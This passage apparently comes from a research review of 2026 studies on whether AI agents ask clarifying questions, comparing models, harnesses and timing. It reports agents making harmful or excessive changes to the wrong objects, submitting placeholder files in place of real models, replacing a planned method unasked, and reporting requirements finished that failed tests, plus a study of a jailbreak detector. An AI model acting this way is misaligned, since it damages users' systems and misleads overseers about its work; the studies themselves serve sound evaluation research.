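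Stoisser and colleagues report "silent failures" in 16% to 62% of tasks with a hidden metric, but this figure includes submissions that made no real attempt at a model, such as a copy of the sample file. Gemini 3.1 Pro made such a submission in 33% of tasks whether or not it could ask for clarification. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 made far fewer when it could ask (5% instead of 21%), so the missing metric was probably not the main reason the other four models made them. Agents that could not ask built a proper model for the wrong metric in 5% to 18% of tasks, compared with at most 3% when they could ask.

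### Not noticing, guessing, and asking the wrong question

An agent that chooses the wrong interpretation of a task may have missed the intended one, noticed both and guessed, or asked about something else. To distinguish the first two cases, a language model read the reasoning, code and final messages from runs in which the agents asked no question.

When the metric was hidden, the agents almost never noticed. Four of the five models never mentioned that it was missing, and Gemini 3 Flash only hinted at it in 9% of runs. A hidden target was easier to see:

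| Model | Said the target was unclear | Hinted at it | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 28% | 41% |

Gemini 3 Flash thus usually detected that it was guessing, but it never invited the user to correct the guess in its final message. Only GPT-5.4 did so, in 4% of runs. The experiment encouraged guessing, because agents had no way to ask questions in these runs and the prompt required a finished file. But an agent could still have added a sentence such as "I assumed you wanted `val_1`; tell me if that's wrong." Four of the five models named their choice in at least half of their final messages, so an attentive user could have caught some of the mistakes.

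Asking the wrong question is harder to measure. GPT-5.4 asked something on 94% of the 51 tasks with a hidden target but still predicted the wrong target on 24%. It got 12 tasks wrong and had failed to ask on only three, so on at least nine it either asked about something else or didn't act on the answer. GPT-5.4 Nano asked on every task and still got about nine wrong. Stoisser and colleagues classify the questions on ambiguous tasks only for runs with a stricter prompt, and at most 8% of those runs contained a question on the wrong topic.

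### Needless questions on clear tasks

The agents could also ask about the original tasks, which were clear. Stoisser and colleagues compared two prompts. The permissive one lets the agent ask one question. The cautious one adds that the agent should ask only if the prompt and data can't settle the task, and that needless questions are penalized. The table shows the ask rate in percent, first on ambiguous and then on clear tasks.

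| Model | Target, permissive | Target, cautious | Metric, permissive | Metric, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

With the permissive prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on every task, so its perfect ask rate on ambiguous tasks doesn't show that it can tell them from clear ones. On the clear tasks from the target set, 88% of its runs contained a question about style preferences. Very few of any model's questions were about genuine gaps in the original instructions. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask, likewise found that methods with similar ask rates on vague instructions can differ substantially in how well they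 judge whether a question is needed.

The cautious prompt removed nearly all the needless questions but also most of the useful ones about the metric. Its wording may partly explain this, since an agent can build a working model without knowing the metric and could reasonably decide that the task was solvable as it stood. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also found prompting insufficient, as their models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help.

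Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably tell when to ask. That is fair for four of the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did quite well with the cautious prompt, asking on 94% of the tasks with a hidden target, 70% of those with a hidden metric, and none of the clear ones.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result for the metric is surprising because the model never mentioned the missing metric when it couldn't ask questions. Having the option to ask may have led it to look for gaps it would otherwise have overlooked. If so, how often an agent asks depends partly on the software around the model.

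### The same model in different harnesses

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, ran two models in more than one harness. Their 69 tasks come from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running, and include deleting old branches of a project and restarting a service. They wrote 32 instructions for each task, 2,208 in all, by varying three things:

- how clearly the instruction states the action (four levels),
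- how precisely it identifies the object, from a full name to something like "the old one" when several objects fit (four levels),
- whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system (two levels).

The agents worked in isolated copies of the systems and needed no approval for their actions. A program compared each system before and after the run to check whether the agent had changed only the right object. If the agent hadn't acted, a language model classified its final message.

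| Model and harness | Asked | Stopped with a plan or dry run | Acted correctly | Changed the wrong thing or too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 38.3% | 10.4% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 44.5% | 7.0% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 10.5% | 25.7% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 31.8% | 18.6% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 1.7% | 4.2% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

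(The abstract's figure of 55.8% to 67.8% for harmful or excessive actions applies only to runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, it is 27% to 46%.)

Codex-5.1-mini asked the user questions three times as often in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex offers the model an explicit tool for asking the user, which makes a question an obvious next step. They recommend such a tool but didn't test its effect separately, and the two harnesses also differ in other ways, such as their standing instructions. Running OpenCode with and without the tool would test the explanation directly.

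The model mattered at least as much as the harness. Within OpenCode, ask rates ranged from 1.7% to 38.3% across models, while Haiku asked only about six percentage points more often in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, than in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues therefore regard asking as mainly a property of the model, though the harness can encourage or suppress it.

Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in the Codex harness but was no safer there. It made harmful or excessive changes in about 32% of runs in both harnesses, and its correct actions fell by ten points in Codex. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and dry runs rather than bad guesses. Some of those correct actions may have been lucky guesses, though, and in those cases asking would have been better.

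The agents asked more often as the object became less certain, but hardly more often when a mistake would do greater damage. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can see several branches and ask which one the user means, while a warning of danger doesn't identify any particular missing fact. This also fits the results of *Ambig-DS*, where two possible targets are visible in the table but nothing in the data shows that a metric is missing.

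### Twenty combinations of model and harness

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison with newer models, testing every combination of five models and four harnesses. It adapts 48 tasks, such as summarising sales data or scheduling a meeting, and uses seven versions of each. One version is complete, and each of the other six makes either the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete instruction is to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version replaces the line count with "a suitable summary", and the version with a missing goal gives only the file's location. Each combination was run three times on every version of every task, for a total of 20,160 runs (48 × 7 × 20 × 3).

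Nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues instead estimated the value of an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version. The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions.

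| What was unclear | Asked | Succeeded | Estimate with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates assume that an answer supplies all the missing information and that the agent has done no damage before asking. Even so, success stays far below 76.5% because most agents never ask.

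The zero for missing constraints looks worse than it is, because the agents had to obey rules that nobody had told them, and some instructions misled them. In the scheduling task, the complete version forbids access to certain protected files. The version with missing constraints instead instructs the agent to use any validation material that seems useful, and an agent that does so fails.

Ask rates, averaged over the six incomplete versions, varied widely among the combinations:

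| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |

DeepSeek-v4 Pro asked for clarification in 3% of runs in OpenClaw and 47% in NullClaw. The average ask rate varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models (standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 points), but nearly all of the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw. Without NullClaw, the standard deviations are 0.9 points between harnesses and 2.7 between models, so the model matters more.

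No harness makes every model ask for clarification more often. GPT-5.6 Sol asked most in OpenClaw, where three of the other four models asked least. Codex doesn't stand out, even with OpenAI's own models. The large effect that Ji and colleagues found with Codex-5.1-mini may therefore not hold for newer models or in comparisons with harnesses other than OpenCode.

Part of NullClaw's lead came from needless questions. It asked questions 17 percentage points more often than the other harnesses when instructions were incomplete, but also 6 points more often when they were complete. Huang and colleagues don't isolate the feature responsible, so we can't tell from this result whether an "ask the user" tool helps.

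A test in which nobody replies also disadvantages a harness that asks questions. With incomplete instructions, NullClaw succeeded in 19.9% of runs and Codex in 22.2%. With estimated answers, NullClaw leads by 36.0% to 29.6%.

A harness may also affect what an agent does with the answers. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), agents questioned a simulated user and then wrote software requirements. Models asked more effective questions in Claude Code and Codex than they did without a harness, but they wrote worse requirements documents.

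## When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if the agent can expect the answer to improve its work by more than the question costs. In the simplest case, the agent has one reading of the task that it would otherwise act on, and

value of the question = p × L − c

where p is the probability that this reading is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose an agent has to find out what share of TensorFlow.js faults are memory problems, and plans to include faults in the web pages that use the library. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance the client wants only faults in the library itself, that a wrong reading would waste ten hours of work, and that asking takes an hour, most of it spent waiting. Asking saves 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours on average and takes one, so the agent should ask. The break-even point is a 10% chance of a wrong reading. At 5%,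 asking would save only half an hour on average, which isn't worth the wait.

This assumes that the answer settles the matter. If only half of the client's answers did, the question would save 1.5 hours on average, which would still justify asking at 30%. The agent also has to know p roughly. An agent that hasn't noticed the second reading effectively sets p to zero and never asks, however much is at stake.

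### What agents gain from each question

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts a person, it delays the work, and too many questions make people trust the agent less. The paper measures what agents gain from the answers, but doesn't measure these drawbacks.

They started with tasks that agents could complete, or at least make good progress on, and removed facts from the instructions. A language model split each instruction into separate facts and sorted them into four types:

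| Type | What the agent doesn't know | Example of a vague instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce | "Write the summary" |
| Constraint | Which rules or limits apply | "List top customers" |
| Input | Which data or tool to use | "Use the latest dataset" |
| Context | Background that the client takes for granted | "Send the report to the team" |

The model also estimated how much the agent needed each fact and how easily the agent could guess it. Pu and colleagues made each variant by removing one or two facts from a task, then had agents attempt it several times. They called a variant outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and benign if the agent reliably filled the gap itself. They discarded variants that had become different but complete tasks. For example, removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to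 34" leaves "find all users", which is still a clear instruction. This left 285 variants from three existing benchmarks.

On the 100 variants from MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents use tools, the share of tasks solved rose by 32 percentage points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they could question a simulated user. But Sonnet asked 186 questions over 300 runs, and GPT-5.2 asked roughly 480, so GPT-5.2 gained much less per question on average. These counts don't show which of its questions were useless.

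A second experiment shows more clearly how the gain from extra questions shrinks. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Sonnet about how busy the user was. Without answers to its questions, Sonnet's average score for partial progress was 39.3%. The table shows how many questions it asked in 300 runs and how much the answers raised that score.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain in points |
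|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The 62 questions added between the first and second rows raised the score by 6.6 points, while the 80 added between the second and last rows raised it by only 2.3. Sonnet seems to have asked its more useful questions first, so describing the user as busy removed mostly the less useful ones, though it also removed some that mattered. Whether the last 80 questions were worthwhile depends on the value of the user's time, which the experiment doesn't establish.

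### How an answer loses value during the work

Suppose the agent in the ten-hour study asks after t hours and has to start again if its reading was wrong. An answer can save only the remaining 10 − t hours, so the question is worth 0.3 × (10 − t) − 1 hours. This is half an hour after five hours and zero after about six hours and 40 minutes.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose a general version:

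V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(t) is the value of an answer at time t, before subtracting the cost of asking, and C(t) measures how far the agent has committed itself by then. In the ten-hour study, C(t) is t/10. (Gulati and colleagues define C(t) as the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing fact. Taken literally, that would make a goal worthless to learn after a single action, because every action depends on it. The formula makes more sense if C(t) is the share of the whole job that the agent can no longer change.)

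They expected a missing goal to do damage quickly, because the goal affects everything that follows. A missing input should do so more slowly, because it affects only some steps and the agent may find the right file by itself.

To test this, they took 84 variants from LHAW and supplied the missing fact at a fixed point in each run, whether or not the agent would have asked for it. They did this as follows:

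1. They ran the model three times with the complete instruction and took the average number of actions.
2. They ran it with the incomplete instruction and no way to ask questions.
3. After 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions, the harness inserted a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

For a task that normally takes 14 actions, the message with the missing fact arrived after action 1, 4, 7, 9 or 12. Gulati and colleagues compared these runs with runs that had the complete instruction from the start and runs that never received the fact.

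The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three runs succeeded, where a case is one model attempting one task variant. SWE-Bench Pro tasks are bug fixes and other code changes.

| Benchmark and missing fact | Cases | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
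|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

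The first row shows the paper's most striking result. Learning the goal 10% of the way through an MCP-Atlas run was almost as good as having known it from the start. These runs take only 6 to 20 actions, so a message at 10% arrives after the first or second action. By 30%, about three quarters of the benefit had gone. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data in a form suitable for a spreadsheet, but the models assumed the JSON format. By the halfway point, two out of three had to throw away three to five actions, and by 90%, they had all finished in the wrong format.

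Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent has to learn the goal within the first 10% of a run, but that inputs can wait until about halfway. The evidence for this contrast is weak. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about an input had also lost about three quarters of its benefit by 30% of the run. By halfway, it led never being told by only three points, or about one extra success in 28 cases. On SWE-Bench Pro, the order is reversed. At 90% of the run, answers about goals kept more than half of their early benefit, and answers about inputs kept about a third. This could be because an agent can often revise code late in a run, and because some SWE-Bench Pro runs were so short that all five messages arrived after the first action.

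The abstract's claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none is also too strong. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer 90% of the way through still beat no answer by 12 to 25 points. On MCP-Atlas, some late answers did worse than no answer, but by margins small enough to be due to chance.

The results from the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, don't help settle the matter. Its tasks imitate office work in a software company, and even with complete instructions, the models succeeded in at most 29% of cases, so timing could make little difference. The data on missing context cover too few variants to be useful.

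Asking early still seems the right default. In every row of the table, the answer at 10% gave the best result of the five. An early answer also saves work, even when a late one would have rescued the task. On TheAgentCompany, every action the agent took before a message at 10% also appeared in the runs with complete instructions. When the message came at 90%, nearly 22% of the actions before it did not appear in those runs, although some of them may have taught the agent something useful.

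### When agents ask on their own

Gulati and colleagues also ran three of the models on TheAgentCompany with a tool for asking the user, 100 sessions each:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

These rates are low, given that the prompt warned the models critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Some of the variants were benign, so the ideal rate was below 100%, but Gemini's rate of zero is still hard to justify.

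The rates also depend on the set-up. On incomplete tasks from the same benchmark, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The models rank in the same order as in the previous set-up, but Sonnet asked more than three times as often as it did there.

Every question about a goal came too late by the standard Gulati and colleagues derive from their first experiment. But the sharp drop in the value of an answer about the goal comes from MCP-Atlas, and the models asked their questions on TheAgentCompany, where the timing of such an answer made no clear difference. An agent may also have a good reason to wait, such as looking for the missing fact in the files first. Sonnet succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, even though GPT-5.2 asked earlier and more often. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that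 Sonnet's questions were better.

### Facts that would change the plan

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle to measure whether agents ask about the right things. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts or routing vehicles. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records, and a person or a simulated operator knows the missing facts. Because these are optimisation problems, a program called a solver can find the best plan with and without each fact.

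In one task, two vehicles take passengers from door to door. The records say that vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which doesn't change the best plan, though it sounds just as important. Tang and colleagues call this second kind of fact a twin. An agent that thinks about what its plan depends on should uncover more of the relevant facts than of the twins.

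They score a plan's loss as 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise as the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan. The importance of a fact is its regret:

regret = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

Suppose the shortest plan is 100 km long but brings vehicle 1 back too late for the new deadline, and the shortest plan that meets the deadline is 120 km long. The 100 km plan has a loss of 1 if the deadline is real. The 120 km plan works either way, but if there is no deadline it is 20% longer than necessary, which is a loss of 0.2. The 120 km plan is therefore the safest choice, and the regret is 0.2.

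A fact can make the outcome worse without causing regret, which is the loss from acting without knowing that fact. In a task about blending sweets, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but leaves the best recipe the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking about that price. A change in the price of maltose does alter the best recipe, so asking about it is useful.

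Regret doesn't include the probability that the agent is wrong or the cost of asking, both of which are in the formula at the start of this section. A fact with a small positive regret may not be worth an hour's wait. A fact's regret can also change as the agent learns other facts. In the vehicle task, the new deadline for vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 if the agent knows only the records, but 0.007 once it knows all the other facts. The regret for a 25-minute limit on each ride instead rises from 0 to 0.141. An agent therefore can't rely on ranking all its questions once at the start.

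The results with a simulated operator, before the agent submitted its first plan, were as follows:

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | First plans that could not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

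When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information. The models that regularly asked questions learned relevant facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than twins. This difference disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

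The benchmark's rules make this harder than it would be with a helpful colleague. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so "Has anything changed today?" reveals nothing. Without this rule, an agent could get every fact with a single question, and the test would not measure how well it chooses what to ask. But in real work that broad question may be the best one, particularly when the records list hundreds of objects. Tang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that an agent could use its solver to find out which unknown facts would change the plan and ask about those first.

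### What people leave out of their replies

The same benchmark shows that simulated users can misrepresent how people reply. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, which produced 321 replies. In 43% of their replies after the agent submitted a wrong plan, the participants rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary language model playing the same role did this in only 7% of replies, and it also wrote longer replies.

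This made only a small difference to the final plans. With human operators, 7.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's final plans were unworkable, and with the language model, 6.1% were. The agent could revise its plan twice, and it could tell from even an unexplained rejection that something was wrong. The sessions used 22 of the smaller tasks, and missing explanations might matter more in larger ones, where a plan can have more faults.

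The participants weren't experts in planning. They often left out the relevant hidden fact, even though it was on their screen and they were free to copy it. A researcher who has to remember why a labelling rule exists may explain even less. Experiments in which a simulated client always supplies the missing fact, such as *Ambig-DS*, therefore probably make questions look more valuable than they would be with people. Tang and colleagues used the human replies to build a more realistic simulator, which withholds the correcting fact 48% of the time and produced the results in the table above.

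### Requirements spread among colleagues

In an organisation, several people usually hold the missing facts. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) puts coding agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. Each of the 101 assignments begins with a brief handoff, and the agent has to get the rest of the requirements from colleagues and written records before it implements the change. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), each assignment's requirements are spread among six colleagues on average, and an agent has eight hours.

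The best models passed about 63% of the tests for the new features but completed hardly any assignments, because an assignment counted as complete only if all its tests passed. GPT-6 Astra completed eight and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages and learned roughly 2% of the requirements that only colleagues knew.

On average, 93% of Opus's first questions about an item of work went to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was poor follow-up. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, Opus never got back to them. A harness could keep a list of unanswered questions and periodically put it back into the agent's context, though neither source reports testing this.

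Supplying every requirement at the start raised GPT-6 Astra's test pass rate by 16 points, to about 79%, but the number of assignments it completed stayed at eight. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, so a single mistake can make the agent fail an assignment it otherwise understood.

An agent can also learn a requirement and then fail to act on it. In 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, Opus knew the requirement but didn't implement it correctly. It reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them failed their tests. An answer is therefore worth less than the formula for the value of a question implies, because the formula assumes that the agent will use the answer properly.

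The colleagues were themselves a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so real ones might reply differently.

### Training a model to ask useful questions

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to ask questions about incomplete bug reports. It asks all its questions before another model starts fixing the bug.

To find out which information helps an agent fix bugs, one study removed parts of 700 bug reports, which cut the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure appeared to matter most, followed by details of how to implement the fix, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish the order. The study also compared questions that a user could answer with questions that a user probably couldn't. For example, a user can copy a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to an error) from the screen,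 but answering "What is the middleware execution order?" requires knowing how the program works internally.

During training, CLARITI wrote sets of questions and another language model graded them in four stages:

1. Does the report already contain the answer?
2. Are the questions specific to this report, or could they go with any bug?
3. Could the user answer them?
4. Do they ask for the kinds of information that help most?

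A set of questions that failed any stage received no reward. Otherwise, its reward was the average of the four scores, and training made highly rewarded questions more likely. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't reward successful repairs directly because running an agent for every set would have taken too much computing power.

They tested the questions on 250 incomplete reports, with the same repair agent throughout:

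| Who asked the questions | Bugs repaired | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, so its real advantage is that it asked two fewer questions per report. It made up three quarters of the drop in success caused by missing information.

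One report described unwanted spaces in PDF files produced by the documentation tool Sphinx. CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the gaps were ordinary spaces or "glue", the stretchable space that the typesetting program TeX inserts. Few users would know the answer. In a report about the plotting library Matplotlib, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none.

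When the researchers removed the stage that checks whether users can answer the questions, the repair rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context, but their own figures make this doubtful. GPT-5 Nano's questions were equally hard to answer by their measure, and it asked twice as many, yet the agent repaired 29.6% of the bugs with them. Removing the stage may have changed the questions in some other way.

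The simulated users answered from the full report, so the results don't show how real users would handle these questions. The same approach could help an agent choose what to ask the researchers who commissioned a fault study, but the approach would need examples of answers that changed past studies.

### Going ahead without an answer

The opposing policy is to choose one interpretation of the request, record it and continue. An argument for this policy is that a wrong choice is often easy to correct. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents a system that estimates the benefit of asking and of acting immediately, then picks the better option. In a question-answering task where users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the system often estimated no benefit from asking first. A wrong answer matters little in this task because a short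 answer takes seconds to redo.

A longer study can be quicker to correct if the agent records its assumptions. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for theoretical physics that must write down its reading of an ambiguous problem before it derives anything. Later steps that rely on this reading refer back to it, so a researcher can see which results would change with it. Suppose such a record reduces the time lost to a wrong reading in the ten-hour study from ten hours to two hours of relabelling. At a 30% chance of being wrong, the expected time lost is 0.6 hours, less than the hour it takes to ask.

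The agent can also run the analysis under both readings. For the share of memory problems, it could collect all the faults, mark which ones are in the library, and report two percentages. If the extra analysis takes ten minutes, this is better than waiting an hour for an answer, and the client may find the comparison useful. In *Ambig-DS*, an agent allowed to submit two files could have predicted both possible targets and labelled each one. But five independent choices between two readings produce 2⁵ = 32 versions of the analysis, and somebody has to read all the results.

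The example so far values an hour of computing the same as an hour of a person's attention. If the agent's hour is worth only a fifth as much, a wrong reading wastes the equivalent of two hours of the person's time instead of ten, and a 30% chance of a wrong reading again gives an expected loss of 0.6 hours. Cheap computing therefore favours going ahead without asking, unless the client needs the result soon.

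In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who supervised a web-browsing agent wanted to see the paths it had not taken and liked being able to answer questions while it worked. But the researchers expect that asking about every decision, such as whether to trust a source, would overburden people, and they suggest listing the smaller assumptions instead.

Going ahead without asking is a poor policy when the agent can't undo a mistake. If it deletes the wrong branch of a shared project, the branch may be unrecoverable even if the agent recorded its assumption accurately. The policy also relies on somebody noticing the error and explaining it, but the human operators in Tang and colleagues' study often rejected a plan without saying what was wrong. A short list of assumptions might help, since the client could point to the false one.

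A record of assumptions is useful only if the client or the agent acts on it. The agent in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), which designs mechanical parts, asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Restricting it to questions about items it had marked as assumed removed these needless questions, but also lost three correct outcomes, because the agent did not ask about some of the marked items. The agent also has to notice that it is making an assumption before it can record it or ask about it.

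An agent can sometimes keep working after it asks a question. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents handle missing information, distinguishes agents that ask and wait from agents that ask and continue. Continuing makes sense if the next steps are the same under both readings. For the study of TensorFlow.js faults, the agent could send its question and download the bug reports while it waits. This requires a harness that keeps the run going after the agent asks the user a question. The question would then take a few minutes of the client's time instead of holding up the work for an hour, and it would be worth asking even if the chance of a wrong reading were 5%.

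## Agents that attempt a whole research project

The experiments described so far each tested one ability or one step of a study. In a whole project, each step builds on the last, so an agent that misreads the plan early can spend the rest of the project testing the wrong thing. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that a conference accepted.

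### Six modules and a coding agent

Trehan and Chopra wanted to see how far models could get with basic tools and little supporting software. They divided the work among six modules, all running on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. **Idea generation** combines two published papers into a new research idea.
2. **Hypothesis generation** turns the idea into claims that an experiment could refute, and names the datasets and measures.
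3. **Experiment planning** writes step-by-step instructions for a coding agent.
4. **Output evaluation** checks whether the experiment really tested the hypothesis and whether the statistics are sound.
5. **Revision** decides after a failure whether to change the idea, change the hypotheses or get advice.
6. **Paper outlining** plans the paper and its charts.

Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the experiments and later wrote the paper from the outline. The experiments ran on Modal, a service that rents out computing power.

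The modules had four tools, one each to read a file, write a file, list the files in a folder and search the web through another model. Everything a project produced went into one shared folder, and each module chose which files to read. This is dynamic retrieval applied to the project's own records. None of the tools let a module ask a person a question, and when the revision module needed advice, another language model provided it.

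### Three failures and one accepted paper

| Project | Idea | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MARL-1 | Agents that learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in a card game | Failed during implementation |
| WM-1 | Planning ahead in an unpredictable environment | Failed evaluation, after the coding agent had replaced the planned method |
| WM-2 | Training a model of an environment on a vision model's output instead of on pixels | Failed evaluation, because the method used for comparison did not work |
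| AS-1 | Detecting prompts that try to get round a model's safety training | Accepted, as a paper on why the detector fails |

In WM-2, the new method had to be compared with Dreamer, an existing method that learns by acting in an environment, but the plan had Dreamer learn from fixed recordings instead. The coding agent then rewrote Dreamer for a different programming library because the prompt mentioned "modern ML practices". The rewritten version received zeros in place of the environment's rewards, so the part that learns which situations are valuable had nothing to learn from. Printing the rewards once would have exposed this. The evaluation module eventually detected that Dreamer was performing 95% below its published level, which made any comparison meaningless.

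The successful project started from the idea that a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safety training) would make a model's answers inconsistent. The detector sends the same prompt several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates their semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p꜀ log₂ p꜀

Here p꜀ is the share of answers in group c. If three of five answers refuse, one complies and one hedges, H is about 1.37, and the detector would treat the prompt as suspicious. If all five refuse, H is 0 and the prompt passes as harmless. The detector missed 85% to 98% of harmful prompts, mostly because well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time. After the first hypothesis failed, the revision module changed the project into a study of this weakness. (Some of these misses matter less than the percentages suggest, since a model that refuses every time has not been tricked.)

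The paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers criticised its narrow scope and gave it a 4, a borderline accept. The third AI reviewer found no significant weaknesses and gave it a 6, a strong accept.

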